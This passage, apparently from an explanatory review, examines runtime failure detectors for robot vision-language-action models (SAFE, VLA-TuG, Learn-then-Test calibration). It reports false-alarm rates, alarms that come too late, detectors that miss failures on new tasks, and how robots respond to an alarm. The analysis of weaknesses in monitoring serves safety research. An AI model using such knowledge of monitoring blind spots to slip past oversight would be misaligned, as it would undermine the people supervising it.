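| 10% | 10% | 15% | 34% | 26% |
| 20% | 18% | 31% | 54% | 47% |
| 40% | 39% | 74% | 82% | 80% |

The detector's average false-alarm rate stayed within each limit on known tasks but exceeded every limit on new tasks, where the detector also caught fewer failures in time.

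Their alternative, Learn-then-Test, accepts a threshold only if recorded runs give strong evidence that it meets both a false-alarm limit and a target for catching failures in time. With 80 successful runs and a limit of 20%, a threshold could raise at most six false alarms and still pass. If no threshold passes, the method supplies none, but engineers at least learn before deployment that the detector isn't good enough. For limits of 15% or more, no threshold passed in 4 to 7 of the 14 experiments.

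When the method supplied a threshold, the 20% limit held on new tasks in five experiments out of seven, compared with three out of 14 for SAFE's method. However, most of this robustness seems to come from thresholds that were more conservative than the limit required. The accepted thresholds produced false alarms on 10% of successful runs on known tasks and 16% on new tasks, and caught 37% of failures on new tasks in time. A simpler conformal threshold with a 10% limit had almost the same results, at 9%, 16% and 35%. Learn-then-Test's guarantee holds only if new runs resemble the calibration runs, so it doesn't cover new tasks.

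### How early the warnings come

A detector can have a high AUC and still warn too late. Gu and colleagues calculate AUC from the highest score in the whole run, so an alarm counts even if it comes after the robot has dropped something. In the two failed physical runs they illustrate, the alarm came after the robot had frozen or the object had slipped from its gripper. Lee and Har report that their alarms came on average 56% of the way through a failed run, but a run can continue long after the decisive mistake, so this figure doesn't show whether the alarms came before it.

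SAFE's training treats every step of a failed run as a failure, including those after an object has fallen, so the detector partly learns to recognise failures that have already happened. Podolinsky and colleagues instead use an AI model to mark, on video, when each mistake first became apparent, and they train VLA-TuG only on what happened up to that moment. When they trained VLA-TuG the way SAFE is trained, its early-detection score on new kinds of task fell by 45%.

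Even so, with SAFE's calibration and a 20% false-alarm limit, more than half of the failures on new tasks had no timely alarm. An alarm at the moment of failure also counts as timely, although it comes too late to prevent the failure.

On a physical arm doing a new task, VLA-TuG scored 26% for early detection and SAFE scored 25%, not far above the 20% that random alarms could reach. Moving the marked failure times by one second put SAFE ahead.

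### After the alarm

In *ActFovea* (2026), a robot can respond to an alarm by moving less, carrying out fewer movements before planning again, or holding still. In the paper's "safe failure" mode, the software only suppresses motion. That may be enough for an empty gripper above a table, but not for an arm pressing on someone's hand.

Podolinsky and colleagues demonstrate a more active response. VLA-TuG predicts the type of failure as well as its likelihood, and the software pauses the robot, nudges the gripper towards the right place and lets the VLA model continue. In one demonstration, this let the robot pick up a mushroom it would otherwise have missed. The researchers didn't measure how often such corrections work. After a correction, the same VLA model also resumes control in the scene that caused the alarm.
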